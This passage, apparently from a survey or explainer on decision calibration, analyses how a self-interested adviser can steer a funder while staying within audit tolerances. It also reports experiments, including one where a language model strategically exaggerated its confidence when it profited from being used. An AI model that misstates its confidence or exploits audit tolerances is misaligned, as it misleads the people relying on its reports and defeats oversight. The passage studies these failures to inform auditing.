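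These results describe two parties who each make good use of their own information, but the pooling adviser avoids doing so. It could answer every proposal with the same forecasts of 0.83, 0.5 and 0. These forecasts are unbiased however the funder uses the category and earlier replies to choose its proposals, and the funder would soon agree with them. The adviser violates the stronger requirement, because a model with its information could separate the successes from the 10 hidden failures. But an auditor would need access to the features that the adviser withheld to show this.

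## How much steering do small calibration errors allow?

Every real audit has to tolerate some error, because even honest forecasts miss slightly by chance. Suppose the funder accepts forecasts whose error for each action is at most 0.05, averaged over all 100 projects. The forecasts may then overstate or understate the number of successes by up to 5 among the funded projects and by up to 5 among the rejected ones.

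With no error, the fee-seeking adviser could get 60 projects funded by forecasting 0.5 for all 30 successes and 30 failures. It now forecasts 0.5 for *n* projects, still including all 30 successes, and 0 for the rest. The forecasts imply 0.5*n* successes among the funded projects and 30 occur, so the error is

(0.5*n* − 30)/100 = 0.005*n* − 0.30.

This stays within 0.05 as long as *n* is at most 70. The adviser can't do better, because every funded project needs a forecast of at least 0.5 and there are only 30 successes to include.

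| Tolerance | Projects funded | Successes among them | Funder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 62 | 30 | −2 |
| 0.05 | 70 | 30 | −10 |
| 0.10 | 80 | 30 | −20 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 30 | −40 |

Truthful pooling leaves the funder no worse off than it would be without an adviser, but with a tolerance of 0.05, the funder loses 10 that it would have kept by rejecting everything.

The funder's swap regret is therefore 10, or 0.1 per project. If we rescale the payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so that funding yields *y* and rejecting yields 0.5, then *L* is 1 and the regret is 0.05 per project. The general bound, 2*L*|*A*|*e*, is 0.2, four times the actual regret, partly because the forecasts for the rejected projects contain no error.

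A funder that knows its tolerance can allow for it by raising its threshold. If it funds only projects with a forecast of at least 0.584, the adviser can get at most 59 funded, and the funder no longer loses money. As before, though, a higher threshold rules out some worthwhile projects.

A fixed tolerance lets the adviser collect its extra fees in every round. The shrinking tolerance in Jain and Perchet's test prevents this. If the tolerance after *T* forecasts is *T*^(−1/3), for example, it is 0.1 after 1,000 projects and 0.01 after a million. At two extra fees for each overstated success, the adviser could have gained up to 200 extra fees from the first 1,000 projects, or one for every five projects, and up to 20,000 from the first million, or one for every 50.

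### The best way to spend an error budget

Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out how an adviser should use a given error budget. Their adviser knows the true probability for every kind of case, and the decision-maker takes forecasts at face value as long as their error stays within the budget. They mostly measure error by expected calibration error, the average gap between each forecast value and its success rate. For the scheme above, this measure gives the same result as the check by action. The 70 projects forecast at 0.5 succeed at a rate of 3/7, so the average gap is 0.7 × (0.5 − 3/7) = 0.05.

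The budget can instead limit the largest gap at any forecast value. With a limit of 0.05, at least 45% of the projects forecast at 0.5 must succeed. The adviser can then get only 66 projects funded, and the funder loses 6.

The main theorem shows that when the adviser's payoff depends only on the decision-maker's action, some optimal set of forecasts is too high at the top of the scale, too low at the bottom, and exactly right in between. Either the overstatement or the understatement may be absent. The funding adviser, for instance, has no reason to understate anything.

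Exchanging cases between groups shows why the errors belong at the ends. Suppose an adviser forecasts 0.6 for 20 projects, of which 10 succeed, and 0.9 for another 20, of which 18 succeed. The lower forecast is too high by 2 successes and the upper one is exact. If the adviser exchanges 2 successes in the upper group for 2 failures in the lower group, the lower forecast becomes exact and the upper one is too high by 2 successes. The adviser still makes the same number of forecasts at each value, so its payoff and total error stay the same. If all 20 projects in the upper group had succeeded, the same exchange would have made both forecasts exact, and the adviser could have introduced the same amount of error elsewhere.

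An adviser who benefits from extreme forecasts will exaggerate both high and low chances. For example, the financial app in Jain and Perchet knows each day whether the chance of a good market is 5% or 95%. If it gains only from its reputation for precision, which grows with the squared distance between the forecast and 50%, and its average calibration error can be at most 0.01, it does best to announce certainty (0% or 100%) on one day in five and the truth on the others. Each false announcement is off by 5 percentage points, so the error averages 1 point, or 0.01, over all days.

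In the funding example, permission to overstate one more success is worth two fees to the adviser. Feng and Tang prove that, on a plot of the adviser's payoff against the forecast, all the forecasts that are too high lie on one straight line, and all those that are too low lie on another with the opposite slope. The slope of the first line is the value to the adviser of one more unit of allowed error. Otherwise the adviser could gain by moving some of its error to a forecast where it earned more per unit.

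Researchers have found neural networks that predict too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom. Feng and Tang suggest that their theorem explains this pattern if we treat the training loss as the adviser's payoff. This is still a conjecture, because the theorem doesn't allow payoffs that depend on the outcome as well as the forecast, as ordinary training losses do.

The proof splits the adviser's work into two steps:

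1. Choose perfectly calibrated forecasts by pooling cases.
2. Announce different numbers for some of the pools, keeping the average change within the budget.

In the funding example, the adviser first pools the 30 successes with 40 failures, which gives a calibrated forecast of 3/7, and forecasts 0 for the other 30 failures. It then shifts the 3/7 forecast to 0.5. Any forecasts within the budget can be replaced by ones made in these two steps, pooling and then shifting, that earn the adviser the same payoff. The constraints on both steps are linear, so the adviser can find its best forecasts by linear programming. With *n* kinds of case, it never needs more than *n* + 2 different forecasts, or more than four for any one kind.

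Feng and Tang also give algorithms for advisers whose payoffs depend on the case and the outcome, such as one who loses money on failed projects. One algorithm comes within any chosen margin of the best payoff, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the inverse of the margin. Another finds the exact optimum in polynomial time when the budget limits the average or largest gap, by searching over recommended actions instead of all possible forecasts. Computation therefore doesn't seriously hinder an adviser who knows the probabilities from exploiting a tolerance.

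A larger tolerance can help the decision-maker. In an example from Feng and Tang, the decision-maker does better with the adviser's best forecasts under a positive budget than with the adviser's best perfectly calibrated forecasts. In our example, though, every increase up to 0.20 costs the funder money.

### Small errors at a sharp threshold

The adviser's gain from a small error can be much larger than the decision-maker's loss. Tang and colleagues show this with an outcome that has a 50% chance in every case. The decision-maker has two actions, one paying *y* and the other paying 1 − *y*, where *y* is the outcome. The best response is the first action if the forecast is above 0.5 and the second if it is below. The adviser earns 1 from the first action and 0 from the second. A forecast of 0.5 + ε therefore always earns the adviser 1, and 0.5 − ε always earns it 0, however small ε is. Both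 have a calibration error of ε. (The paper states the best responses the wrong way round for these payoffs.)

The same thing can happen to the funder. Suppose it considers 100 projects that each have a 49% chance of success, and nobody can tell them apart. An honest forecast of 0.49 leads the funder to reject them all. If an adviser says 0.5 instead, the funder accepts them all. The adviser's fees rise from 0 to 100, while the funder's expected loss is only 2. Detecting the 0.01 error by the earlier rule of two standard errors would take about 10,000 uses.

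The bound on swap regret limits how much the funder can lose, but not how many of the funder's choices the adviser can change. This matters most when an action's consequences fall on other people. If each of the 100 projects would pollute a river, the funder's low regret would not protect the people downstream.

A smooth best response reduces the adviser's power over close decisions. With β = 10, as in the earlier examples, the funder funds about 45 of the 100 projects at a forecast of 0.49 and 50 at a forecast of 0.5. Overstating the chance by one percentage point therefore earns the adviser about 5 extra fees instead of 100.

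The jump at the threshold also makes it harder for the adviser to learn from data. Two almost identical predictors can lead to opposite actions, so the adviser can't reliably estimate its payoff from one by testing the other. This is a problem when the list of candidate predictors is infinite. Tang and colleagues show that the adviser can learn nearly optimal forecasts from such a list if decision-makers respond smoothly and every predictor on the list is close to one in some finite set. Smooth responses therefore limit how much an adviser can steer with a tiny error, but they also make it easier to learn the best way to steer.

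### Decision-makers who learn from their own payoffs

Some decision-makers treat a forecast as a label and learn which action has worked best after it, without checking the forecast itself. Many standard methods of this kind guarantee low ordinary regret, meaning that no single action would have done much better if the decision-maker had used it every time the label appeared. Jain and Perchet show that an adviser facing such a learner can always do at least as well as under a calibration test, and sometimes better.

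They study learners that almost always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far, following Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) and earlier work on selling to learning buyers. Their example has four actions and two states, which we can call dry and rain.

| Action | Adviser's payoff (dry, rain) | Decision-maker's payoff (dry, rain) | Best response when the chance of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
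| A | 2, 2 | 8, 0 | up to 25% |
| B | 0, 4 | 7, 3 | 25% to 50% |
| C | 4, 0 | 3, 7 | 50% to 75% |
| D | 2, 2 | 0, 8 | 75% or more |

The adviser knows that the chance of rain is 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half. Under a calibration test, the adviser can average at most 2 per day.

Now suppose the decision-maker learns from payoffs over 4,400 days. For the first 2,200 days, the adviser says "low" when the chance of rain is 20% and "high" when it is 80%. Then it switches the labels. Here is what happens on the days labelled "low":

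| Days labelled "low" | Actual chance of rain | Decision-maker's action | Adviser's average payoff | Decision-maker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first 1,100 | 20% | A | 2 | 6.4 |
| next 100 | 80% | A | 2 | 1.6 |
| last 1,000 | 80% | B | 3.2 | 3.8 |

After the 100 days in the middle row, it has rained on 25% of all days labelled "low", so B becomes the action with the best total. It remains the best until the end, when the share of rainy days reaches 50%. The days labelled "high" are a mirror image, with D and C in place of A and B. Over the whole period, the adviser averages about 2.55 per day. (Jain and Perchet print 2.57, but their payoffs give 2.55.)

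The decision-maker has no ordinary regret, because it averages 5 per day after "low" and the best single action for all those days would also have averaged 5. But it has a lot of swap regret, because on the 1,000 days when it chose B, choosing D would have averaged 6.4 instead of 3.8.

A calibration test prevents this trick by tying each label to a number. If "low" means 20%, the adviser will fail the test if it keeps using that label on days with an 80% chance of rain. The learner is vulnerable because it gives old experience with a label more weight than the label's current meaning.

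Low swap regret also protects a learner in a repeated game against an opponent who plans ahead and knows how the learner learns. The opponent can earn only slightly more than its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by openly committing to a strategy and letting the learner best respond. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026) describe this general result in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* and credit it to Deng, Schneider and Sivan.

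Low swap regret means that each action *b* was close to the best response to the opponent's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner chose *b*. The opponent could therefore have earned about as much in those rounds by committing to that average behaviour from the start, so exploiting the learner's habits gives the opponent no lasting advantage. In the rain example, the same reasoning would limit the adviser to an average of about 2.

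Low ordinary regret, even over every stretch of rounds, isn't enough to limit an opponent to its Stackelberg value. Fikioris and colleagues describe a game with three actions per player in which a standard learning method has this property, but an opponent can earn about 1/2 per round instead of its Stackelberg value of 1/3. Randomness also matters, because in matching pennies an opponent who can predict a deterministic learner wins every round, although its Stackelberg value is half a win per round.

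### When the decision-maker has a budget

Most funders can't pay for every project they like, so funding one now may rule out another later. With a spending limit, no learner can guarantee low regret against every sequence of events, because whether it should spend now or save depends on what happens later. So no learner can guarantee low swap regret either.

Fikioris and colleagues instead design a learner that forecasts the payoff and cost of each action and plays the best response its budget allows. This response often chooses randomly between two actions. For example, a funder who can afford one project every two rounds might fund with probability 0.5. The forecasts must have low response-calibration error, meaning little bias among rounds with the same response. Two random responses count as the same only if they give each action the same probability. Without a budget, the response can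 always be a single action, and the condition is much like decision calibration.

A mixing probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so grouping rounds by exact response would create infinitely many groups. Instead, for each pair of actions and every threshold *q*, Fikioris and colleagues add up the forecast errors over all rounds in which the probability of the first action was at least *q*. The overall size of these totals limits how much the opponent can gain beyond its Stackelberg value, calculated for a learner with a budget. Their method keeps the opponent's total extra gain over *T* rounds to order √*T*, so the extra gain per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

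A learner with a budget can be safe from manipulation and still choose badly. Two different forecasts may lead to the same cautious action and have errors that cancel, even when the response-calibration error is zero. The learner may then never discover a better action whose average cost fits its budget. Fikioris and colleagues add a second condition, which gives errors about cost more weight when the budget is tight. The learner then also does nearly as well as the best response its budget allows whenever the opponent's strategy stays fixed for long periods.

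### Strategic confidence in a language model

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested whether a language model would misstate its confidence when it gained from being used. In the game, a user can do a task herself at some cost or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent keeps the fee whether it succeeds or fails. Before the user decides, the agent reports high or low confidence. She doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how capable it is, and she sees how well it does only if she delegates the task.

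They prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in the two-round version of the game when the reports affect the agent's payoff. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would treat a failure after a high report as bad luck. The agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation for honesty.

In the main experiment, the researchers told the model its true chance of success, so it didn't have to estimate its own ability. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on the current round. On average, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where it would probably fail. It almost never understated its confidence, reporting high on 98% of the easy tasks. If hard and easy tasks were equally common, about 36% of the high reports would be for hard tasks.

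The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. Where the only equilibrium is to report high confidence on every hard task, it reported high confidence on 72% of hard tasks. This may be because it underestimated how likely the user was to delegate after a high report. Its stated estimates of that chance averaged 68% in situations where she was certain to delegate.

In another experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and judged its own chances of being right. The researchers compared its confidence when they asked it directly with its confidence in the game.

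| Measure | Asked directly | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on correct answers minus that on wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 0.90 | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The first row shows that the model exaggerated its confidence more, and the second shows that its reports were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. An audit could detect the exaggeration fairly quickly. Among answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90, the bias in the game was at least 16 points, and a bias that large reaches two standard errors with about 40 answers. Correcting the bias would not make the reports better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

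Arghal and colleagues estimate how much a user would lose to each problem in the two-round game. With the reporting rates from the main experiment, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. About 71% of this loss comes from missing information, and she could not recover that part even if she knew exactly how the agent reported. She could recover the rest by discounting high reports.

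These experiments used only one language model and simulated the user with a mathematical rule. The estimated losses also depend on the game's payoffs and its two-round length. The game has no long-run audit like the funder's, so we can't tell from the results whether a model would learn to stay just within a tolerance.

When the researchers asked directly, the model's confidence was already 0.096 too high on average. If a user either accepts or rejects each answer, the errors for the two actions must add up to 0.096, so at least one is 0.048 or more. This suggests that an auditor might need a tolerance of about 0.05 just to accept the model's ordinary overconfidence. A more accurate adviser could use the same tolerance to get 70 projects funded instead of 60.

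## When does the guarantee fail for a person who decides?

So far, we have assumed that the funder plays the best response to every forecast, that its money doesn't affect which projects would succeed, that an auditor can find out how rejected projects would have turned out, and that the projects awaiting a decision come from the same population as those in the audit. If one of these assumptions fails, the funder can be misled even by an adviser who passes the audit.

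### When people don't play the best response

Suppose a sceptical funder moves each forecast halfway towards 0.3, the usual success rate, before applying its threshold of 0.5, so it funds only projects forecast at 0.7 or higher. In an earlier example, the adviser forecast 0.9 for 10 projects that all failed, 0.6 for 30 projects of which 27 succeeded, and 0.05 for 60 projects of which 3 succeeded. These forecasts are decision calibrated for a funder that plays the best response, and that funder gains 14. The sceptical funder funds only the 10 projects at 0.9 and loses 10.

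One repair is to put a model of the person into the definition. If *m*(*f*) is the action that the model predicts after forecast *f*, the condition becomes

E[(*Y* − *f*) · 1{*m*(*f*) = *a*}] = 0 for every action *a*.

The sceptical funder's decisions can be modelled by the rule "fund at 0.7 or more". Under that rule, the check shows nine forecast successes and no real ones. Smooth best response is another model of how a person decides.

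The other repair is to sort cases by the action the person actually took, which requires no model of behaviour. The two versions agree if the behaviour model is always right, but they differ when the person uses something besides the forecast. Suppose the adviser forecasts 0.6 for 50 projects, of which 30 succeed, and 0 for another 50, which all fail. The funder has met the teams and turns down 20 of the first 50.

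| Projects | Forecast | Predicted action | Actual action | Successes forecast | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | fund | fund | 18 | 28 |
| 20 | 0.6 | fund | reject | 12 | 2 |
| 50 | 0 | reject | reject | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts are unbiased when the projects are grouped by predicted action, but when they are grouped by actual action, the forecasts are too low by 10 successes among the funded projects and too high by 10 among the rejected ones. The adviser did nothing wrong, since the forecasts are fully calibrated. The funder knew more than the adviser and so earned +26 instead of +10.

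Passing the check when forecasts are grouped by the action actually taken is not very reassuring either. If a funder ignores all advice and rejects everything, all the forecasts fall into one group, and the check reduces to average calibration. The deceptive adviser who gave 0.5 to 60 failures would pass it. The guarantee against swap regret doesn't apply to such a funder, because its proof assumes the person chose the best response.

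An adviser may also be unable to meet the condition for actual actions, because it forecasts before the funder acts. In the table, the adviser couldn't tell the 20 rejected projects from the other 30. If the funder gave its opinion first, the adviser could tell them apart, and would forecast 0.93 for the projects the funder liked and 0.1 for the others. Conversation calibration relies on this kind of exchange.

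*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) also starts from what the person proposes and makes no assumptions about how people behave. For example, a doctor lists the diagnoses she considers possible, and an AI system returns a revised list. The system should rarely drop the right diagnosis if she listed it and usually add it if she didn't. Once the true answer is known, the algorithm adjusts how easily a diagnosis gets onto the list, which keeps both kinds of error below chosen rates over time. In a study with crowdworkers solving picture puzzles, changing these rates shifted people's accuracy in the expected direction. The guarantee covers only the list, so the person can still pick the wrong answer from it.

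The guarantee can also fail when the stakes change. Suppose the funder funds 20 projects in spring, each with a forecast of 0.75, when a failure costs 1, and all 20 succeed. In autumn, when a failure costs 3, the funder funds another 20 at the same forecast, and only 10 succeed. The forecasts predicted 30 successes over the year and 30 occurred, so the pooled check shows no bias. But in autumn the funder expected to break even and lost 20. If the possible stakes are known, the adviser can treat the spring funder and the autumn funder as two decision-makers and check the forecasts for each.

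### Experts who know something the forecaster doesn't

Jessica Hullman, who wrote the 2024 blog post about calibration and trust quoted earlier, objects to treating calibration as the goal when the user is an expert. The claim that one should act on a calibrated forecast assumes that the person has nothing else to go on. But if that were true, we could automate the decision. Organisations keep a doctor involved partly because she may notice things the model can't, and partly because she may recognise when the model's assumptions no longer hold. (Hullman calls the first reason a folk belief that needs evidence of its own.)

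Her second objection is that the guarantee covers only averages, while experts have to answer for single decisions, as when a patient accuses a doctor of negligence. Many predictors can also be calibrated while disagreeing about individuals. Suppose there are two sets of 20 projects, and 15 in each set succeed. One adviser forecasts 0.9 for the first set and 0.6 for the second, and another adviser does the reverse. Both are decision calibrated for the original funder, so passing the check doesn't show whether an applicant's project deserved 0.9 or 0.6. Full calibration would rule out both advisers here, so the objection is stronger against decision calibration than against full calibration.

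An expert's extra knowledge can also make a calibrated forecast hard to use. Suppose the funder forms its own impression of each project before it sees the forecast:

| Projects | Forecast | Funder's impression | Successes | Payoff if funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.6 | good | 10 | −5 |
| 25 | 0.6 | poor | 20 | +15 |
| 25 | 0.4 | good | 15 | +5 |
| 25 | 0.4 | poor | 5 | −15 |

The forecasts are fully calibrated, and the best rule is to fund the two middle rows, which earns +20. But a sensible funder treats both a higher forecast and a better impression as reasons to fund, so if it funds the second row, it must also fund the first. Under this restriction, it does best by funding the first three rows, which earns +15.

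Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, call the missing property alignment. The AI's confidence is aligned with the person's if the chance of success never falls when each confidence rises or stays the same. The maximum alignment error is the largest such fall, 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 in the table. In earlier work, they proved that this error limits how far a rational person who trusts higher confidence more can fall short of the best decisions.

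They tested the idea on 703 people with a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. The participant then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red, and could revise the guess. A correct final guess won a point, worth £0.12, and a wrong one lost a point.

Three groups of about 100 people used the same perfectly calibrated AI but saw different samples of cards. In the least aligned group, the researchers showed too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's confidence suggested, and too many when it was less red. Participants' own impressions therefore misled them about the information missing from the AI's confidence, as in the table. The maximum alignment error was 0.2 in this group, and 0.06 and 0.1 in the other two.

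Alignment mattered most when a person's first guess was not the majority colour in the pile. In those rounds, people in the two better-aligned groups switched to the majority colour at least 15 percentage points more often. Alignment may not explain all of this difference, because the groups also differed in how good their own evidence was.

A fourth group provides a better test. Its members saw the same misleading samples as the least aligned group, but the researchers had used data from 302 other players to adjust the AI's confidence so that it was approximately calibrated for each level of the players' own confidence. This cut the maximum alignment error from 0.2 to 0.12, but people chose the better colour only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for a gain was strong when their first guess was already right and weak when it was wrong. The adjustment resembles decision cross-calibration,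 with the person's confidence in place of a comparison rule.

Alignment can also make it easier to learn how to use advice. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that, with perfect alignment, the best rule at each level of the person's confidence is a single threshold on the AI's confidence. The person needs to learn a few thresholds instead of a separate answer for every pair of confidence values. For 5 levels of human confidence, 100 levels of AI confidence and 10,000 decisions, the paper's formulas give a total regret of about 680 with alignment and 2,200 in the worst case without it, ignoring constants.

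### How people read the numbers

A limited search found no experiment that tested decision-calibrated advice on people. The closest studies vary other kinds of calibration and suggest that better numbers alone may change little.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with American crowdworkers. In the first, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people played loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw the forecast and could revise their rating. Each participant judged 20 cases using one of five versions of the forecasts.

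Calibrating the neural network with isotonic regression reduced its expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But people's ratings followed the calibrated forecasts about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, slightly more for rain and slightly less for loans. People also trusted the versions about equally, except for one with random outcomes.

The researchers had expected people to misread even accurate probabilities. They used a formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, for the weight that people give to a stated probability *p*:

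*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.71, a value estimated from American survey data, people treat a probability of 0.9 as about 0.79 and 0.5 as about 0.46. A funder who read forecasts this way would fund only when the forecast was 0.56 or above, so an audit for that funder should use 0.56 as the threshold.

Nizri and colleagues instead changed the forecasts. Their system states about 0.9, for example, to make people perceive 0.79. People's ratings followed these corrected forecasts more closely than they followed any other version, although for loans the advantage over correcting the uncalibrated forecasts wasn't statistically significant. This result doesn't show whether people decided well, and the rain experiment had no payoff by which to judge their decisions.

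The correction also makes it harder to audit an adviser that has its own interests. The displayed numbers are deliberately miscalibrated, so an adviser paid per funded project could state high numbers and claim to be correcting for human psychology. An auditor would need to see and check the uncorrected forecasts.

Forecasts can also change the people who use them. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) studied whether people's confidence moves towards an AI's when the AI acts as an adviser, a collaborator or a supervised decision-maker. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports that the earlier study found a lasting shift, which made people who were already overconfident less well calibrated.

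The 2026 experiment was an attempt to use this effect. Three hundred novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They saw the correct answer after each of the first 100 judgments, an AI's prediction after each of the next 100, and neither during the last 180. The AI's accuracy was about 94%. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate model. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were more extreme, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

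Calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and frequencies, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group given the AI's cautious, miscalibrated probabilities and hardly changed in the other groups. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in all three groups. The novices had started out far too certain, with almost half of their answers at most 10% or at least 90%. The group with the cautious AI seems to have learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells were hard to judge.

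The experiment measured what people could do afterwards without the advice, so it doesn't show that they decide better with miscalibrated advice in front of them. It also lasted only one session. But the result matters for any condition that relies on a model of the person, because the forecasts may gradually make that model wrong.

### When the action changes the outcome

The proof against swap regret assumes the outcome is fixed before the funder acts. Suppose instead that a grant can help a project finish on time. A finished project is worth 1 to the funder, whoever paid for it, and a grant costs 0.25. The adviser forecasts 0.75 for established teams and 0.1 for new ones, and the funder gives grants to projects with a forecast of at least 0.5.

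| Projects | Would finish without a grant | Would finish with a grant | Forecast | Action | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 established | 28 | 30 | 0.75 | fund | 30 |
| 60 new | 6 | 36 | 0.1 | reject | 6 |

The forecasts match the outcomes for each action, yet the funder is supporting the wrong teams. The 40 grants cost 10 and produce only 2 extra finished projects, while funding the new teams would cost 15 and produce 30 extra. Funded projects finish 65 percentage points more often than rejected ones, but most of this difference is due to confounding by the teams' experience, which affects both who gets a grant and who finishes.

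If the adviser forecast 0.6 for the new teams, the funder would fund them, 36 of the 60 would finish, and the forecasts would again be correct. Both 0.1 and 0.6 come true because the funder acts on them, so an adviser who wants the new teams rejected can forecast 0.1 and keep a perfect record without pooling different cases.

The problem also affects forecasts that state their condition explicitly. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a blog post by FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, gives an example about a legislative pause on training advanced AI in the United States. A language model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused disaster costing over $1 billion if the pause passed, and 8% if it didn't. The explanation it generated was that Congress would probably act only after a severe shock, which would itself make large damages likely. Both forecasts could be accurate, but a policymaker who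 read them as the effect of a pause would wrongly conclude that a pause makes disaster more likely.

As a remedy, FutureSearch tells its forecaster to imagine advising a specific person who will decide soon, and to treat each option as a hypothetical. The company recommends this for grantmaking, where one funder decides, supplies the details and can't easily take the money back. It cites the track record of its underlying forecaster, but a record of ordinary forecasts doesn't show how accurate its causal forecasts are.

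*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) gives a formal treatment of outcome performativity, in which the chance of an outcome depends on both the case and the decision. The forecaster therefore gives a separate probability for each possible decision. For the new teams, an accurate forecaster would give 0.6 with a grant and 0.1 without one, and for the established teams 0.75 and 0.7. The funder could then see how much difference a grant makes for each group.

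Kim and Perdomo extend omniprediction to this setting by proving that one predictor can serve many decision-makers, even if some want to raise the chance of an outcome and others want to lower it. Learning this predictor requires data with randomly assigned decisions, so that the teams with and without grants are alike on average. The number of cases needed grows polynomially with the number of possible decisions and the required accuracy. Their model assumes that decisions don't change who applies or the applicants' characteristics.

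Random assignment is essential here because an ordinary record lets us check only the forecast for the action taken. Suppose an adviser gives each of many new teams a 0.1 chance of success without a grant and a 0.12 chance with one. The funder rejects them all, and about a tenth succeed, as forecast. The chance with a grant was really 0.6, but the record can't reveal that error because none of the teams received one.

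### When rejected projects leave no record

In the original example, where a grant doesn't change whether a project would succeed, a funder who never tries the rejected projects can check the forecasts for "fund" but not those for "reject". In the example with 10 forecasts of 0.9, 30 of 0.6 and 60 of 0.05, the funder can confirm that 27 of the 40 funded projects succeeded, as forecast. The forecasts also implied 3 successes among the 60 rejected projects, but without outcomes the funder can't rule out any number from 0 to 60. The error for rejections could therefore be anywhere from −0.03 to +0.57.

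The missing check on rejected projects doesn't matter much if the adviser gets a fee for every funded project. At least half of the funded projects still have to succeed, so with 30 possible successes the adviser can get at most 60 funded. But the missing check matters a lot if the adviser gains from rejections, as a competitor of the applicants might. Suppose 70 of the 100 projects would succeed. Under the full check, fewer than half of the rejected projects can be successes, so the adviser can hide at most 29 successes among the 30 failures. The funder still funds the other 41 and earns +41. Without the check on rejected projects, the adviser can forecast 0 for all 100, and the funder earns nothing and never finds out that 70 would have succeeded.

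For some decisions, people can see the outcome whichever action they choose. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that a trader can watch the price of stocks they didn't buy, and that doctors often start antibiotics before the test results arrive. Lending, bail and hiring are harder, because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, reoffended or done the job. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

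Retraining a model on accepted cases alone can make it worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give an extreme example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Suppose every loan applicant would repay, but a lender accepts only one type, which makes up 10% of applicants. The lender's model has a single parameter, so raising the predicted chance of repayment for one type lowers it for the other. All the accepted applicants repay, so retraining makes the model as confident as possible in their type and as pessimistic as possible about the other 90%.

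Their fix keeps the rejected applicants in the training data and assumes the worst about them within known limits. If the lender knows, for example, that between 40% and 90% of a rejected group would repay, it trains against a pessimistic estimate based on that range. The resulting model is within a bounded distance of the one complete data would have produced, and that distance shrinks when the ranges are narrower or the lender rejects fewer people. In a lending experiment, the method did nearly as well as training with every outcome.

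An auditor can use ranges in the same way, and can decide where observing more outcomes would help most. *Hidden Tails* (2026) does this for the risk of extreme losses, ranking further observations by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost. Filling in missing outcomes from similar accepted cases is riskier because, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains, a judge may have seen something that the records don't contain. Two defendants with identical files may then differ in whatever made the judge release one and detain the other.

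The random sample of rejected projects described earlier avoids this problem. But if the funder rejects 60 projects per round and tries one in ten of them, it sees only about six outcomes each round, so it may take many rounds to detect a bias unless the bias is very large.

### When somebody filters the cases first

Accurate forecasts can mislead the funder if someone removes some of the projects before the funder sees them. Suppose the adviser forecasts 0.6 for 50 projects, and 30 of them would succeed. A committee then removes the 25 most expensive projects to save money, and only 10 of the remaining 25 would succeed. The funder sees a forecast of 0.6 for each, funds all 25 and expects to earn 5, but loses 5.

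Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, found this pattern in Microsoft's advertising system. A model estimates the probability that an advertisement is relevant to a search, other software filters the candidates, and these estimates then help decide an auction. Before filtering, the expected calibration error was 1.6 percentage points in one region and 1.9 in another. After filtering, it was 7.8 and 8.1, although the model hadn't changed.

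For cases with the same calibrated forecast *S*, the bias among the survivors is

Cov(*Y* − *S*, *A*) / P(*A* = 1),

where *A* is 1 if a case survives the filter and 0 otherwise. In the committee example the covariance is −0.1 and half of the projects survive, so the bias is −0.2, which is the difference between 0.4 and 0.6. The bias is zero if the filter's choices carry no information about the outcome beyond the forecast. A filter that uses only the forecast meets this condition, and so does random removal.

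A filter that uses only the forecast can break decision calibration, but not full calibration. In the earlier example, 20 projects were forecast at 0.9 and 20 at 0.6, and 15 in each set succeeded. The errors cancel if the funder sees all 40 projects. If a committee forwards only those with a forecast of at least 0.8, the funder sees 20 projects with 18 expected successes and 15 actual ones.

In the advertising system, almost all of the bias after filtering came from information that the filter had and the score lacked. In the first region, the scores of candidates that survived the filter were 7.3 points too high on average. Differences between survivors and other candidates with similar scores added 7.5 points to the bias, while error already present in the scores and a changed mix of high and low scores slightly offset it. Simulations on two public datasets support this explanation. In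 one, the bias after filtering grew from less than 1 point to about 7 when the filter could use features that the researchers had withheld from the score.

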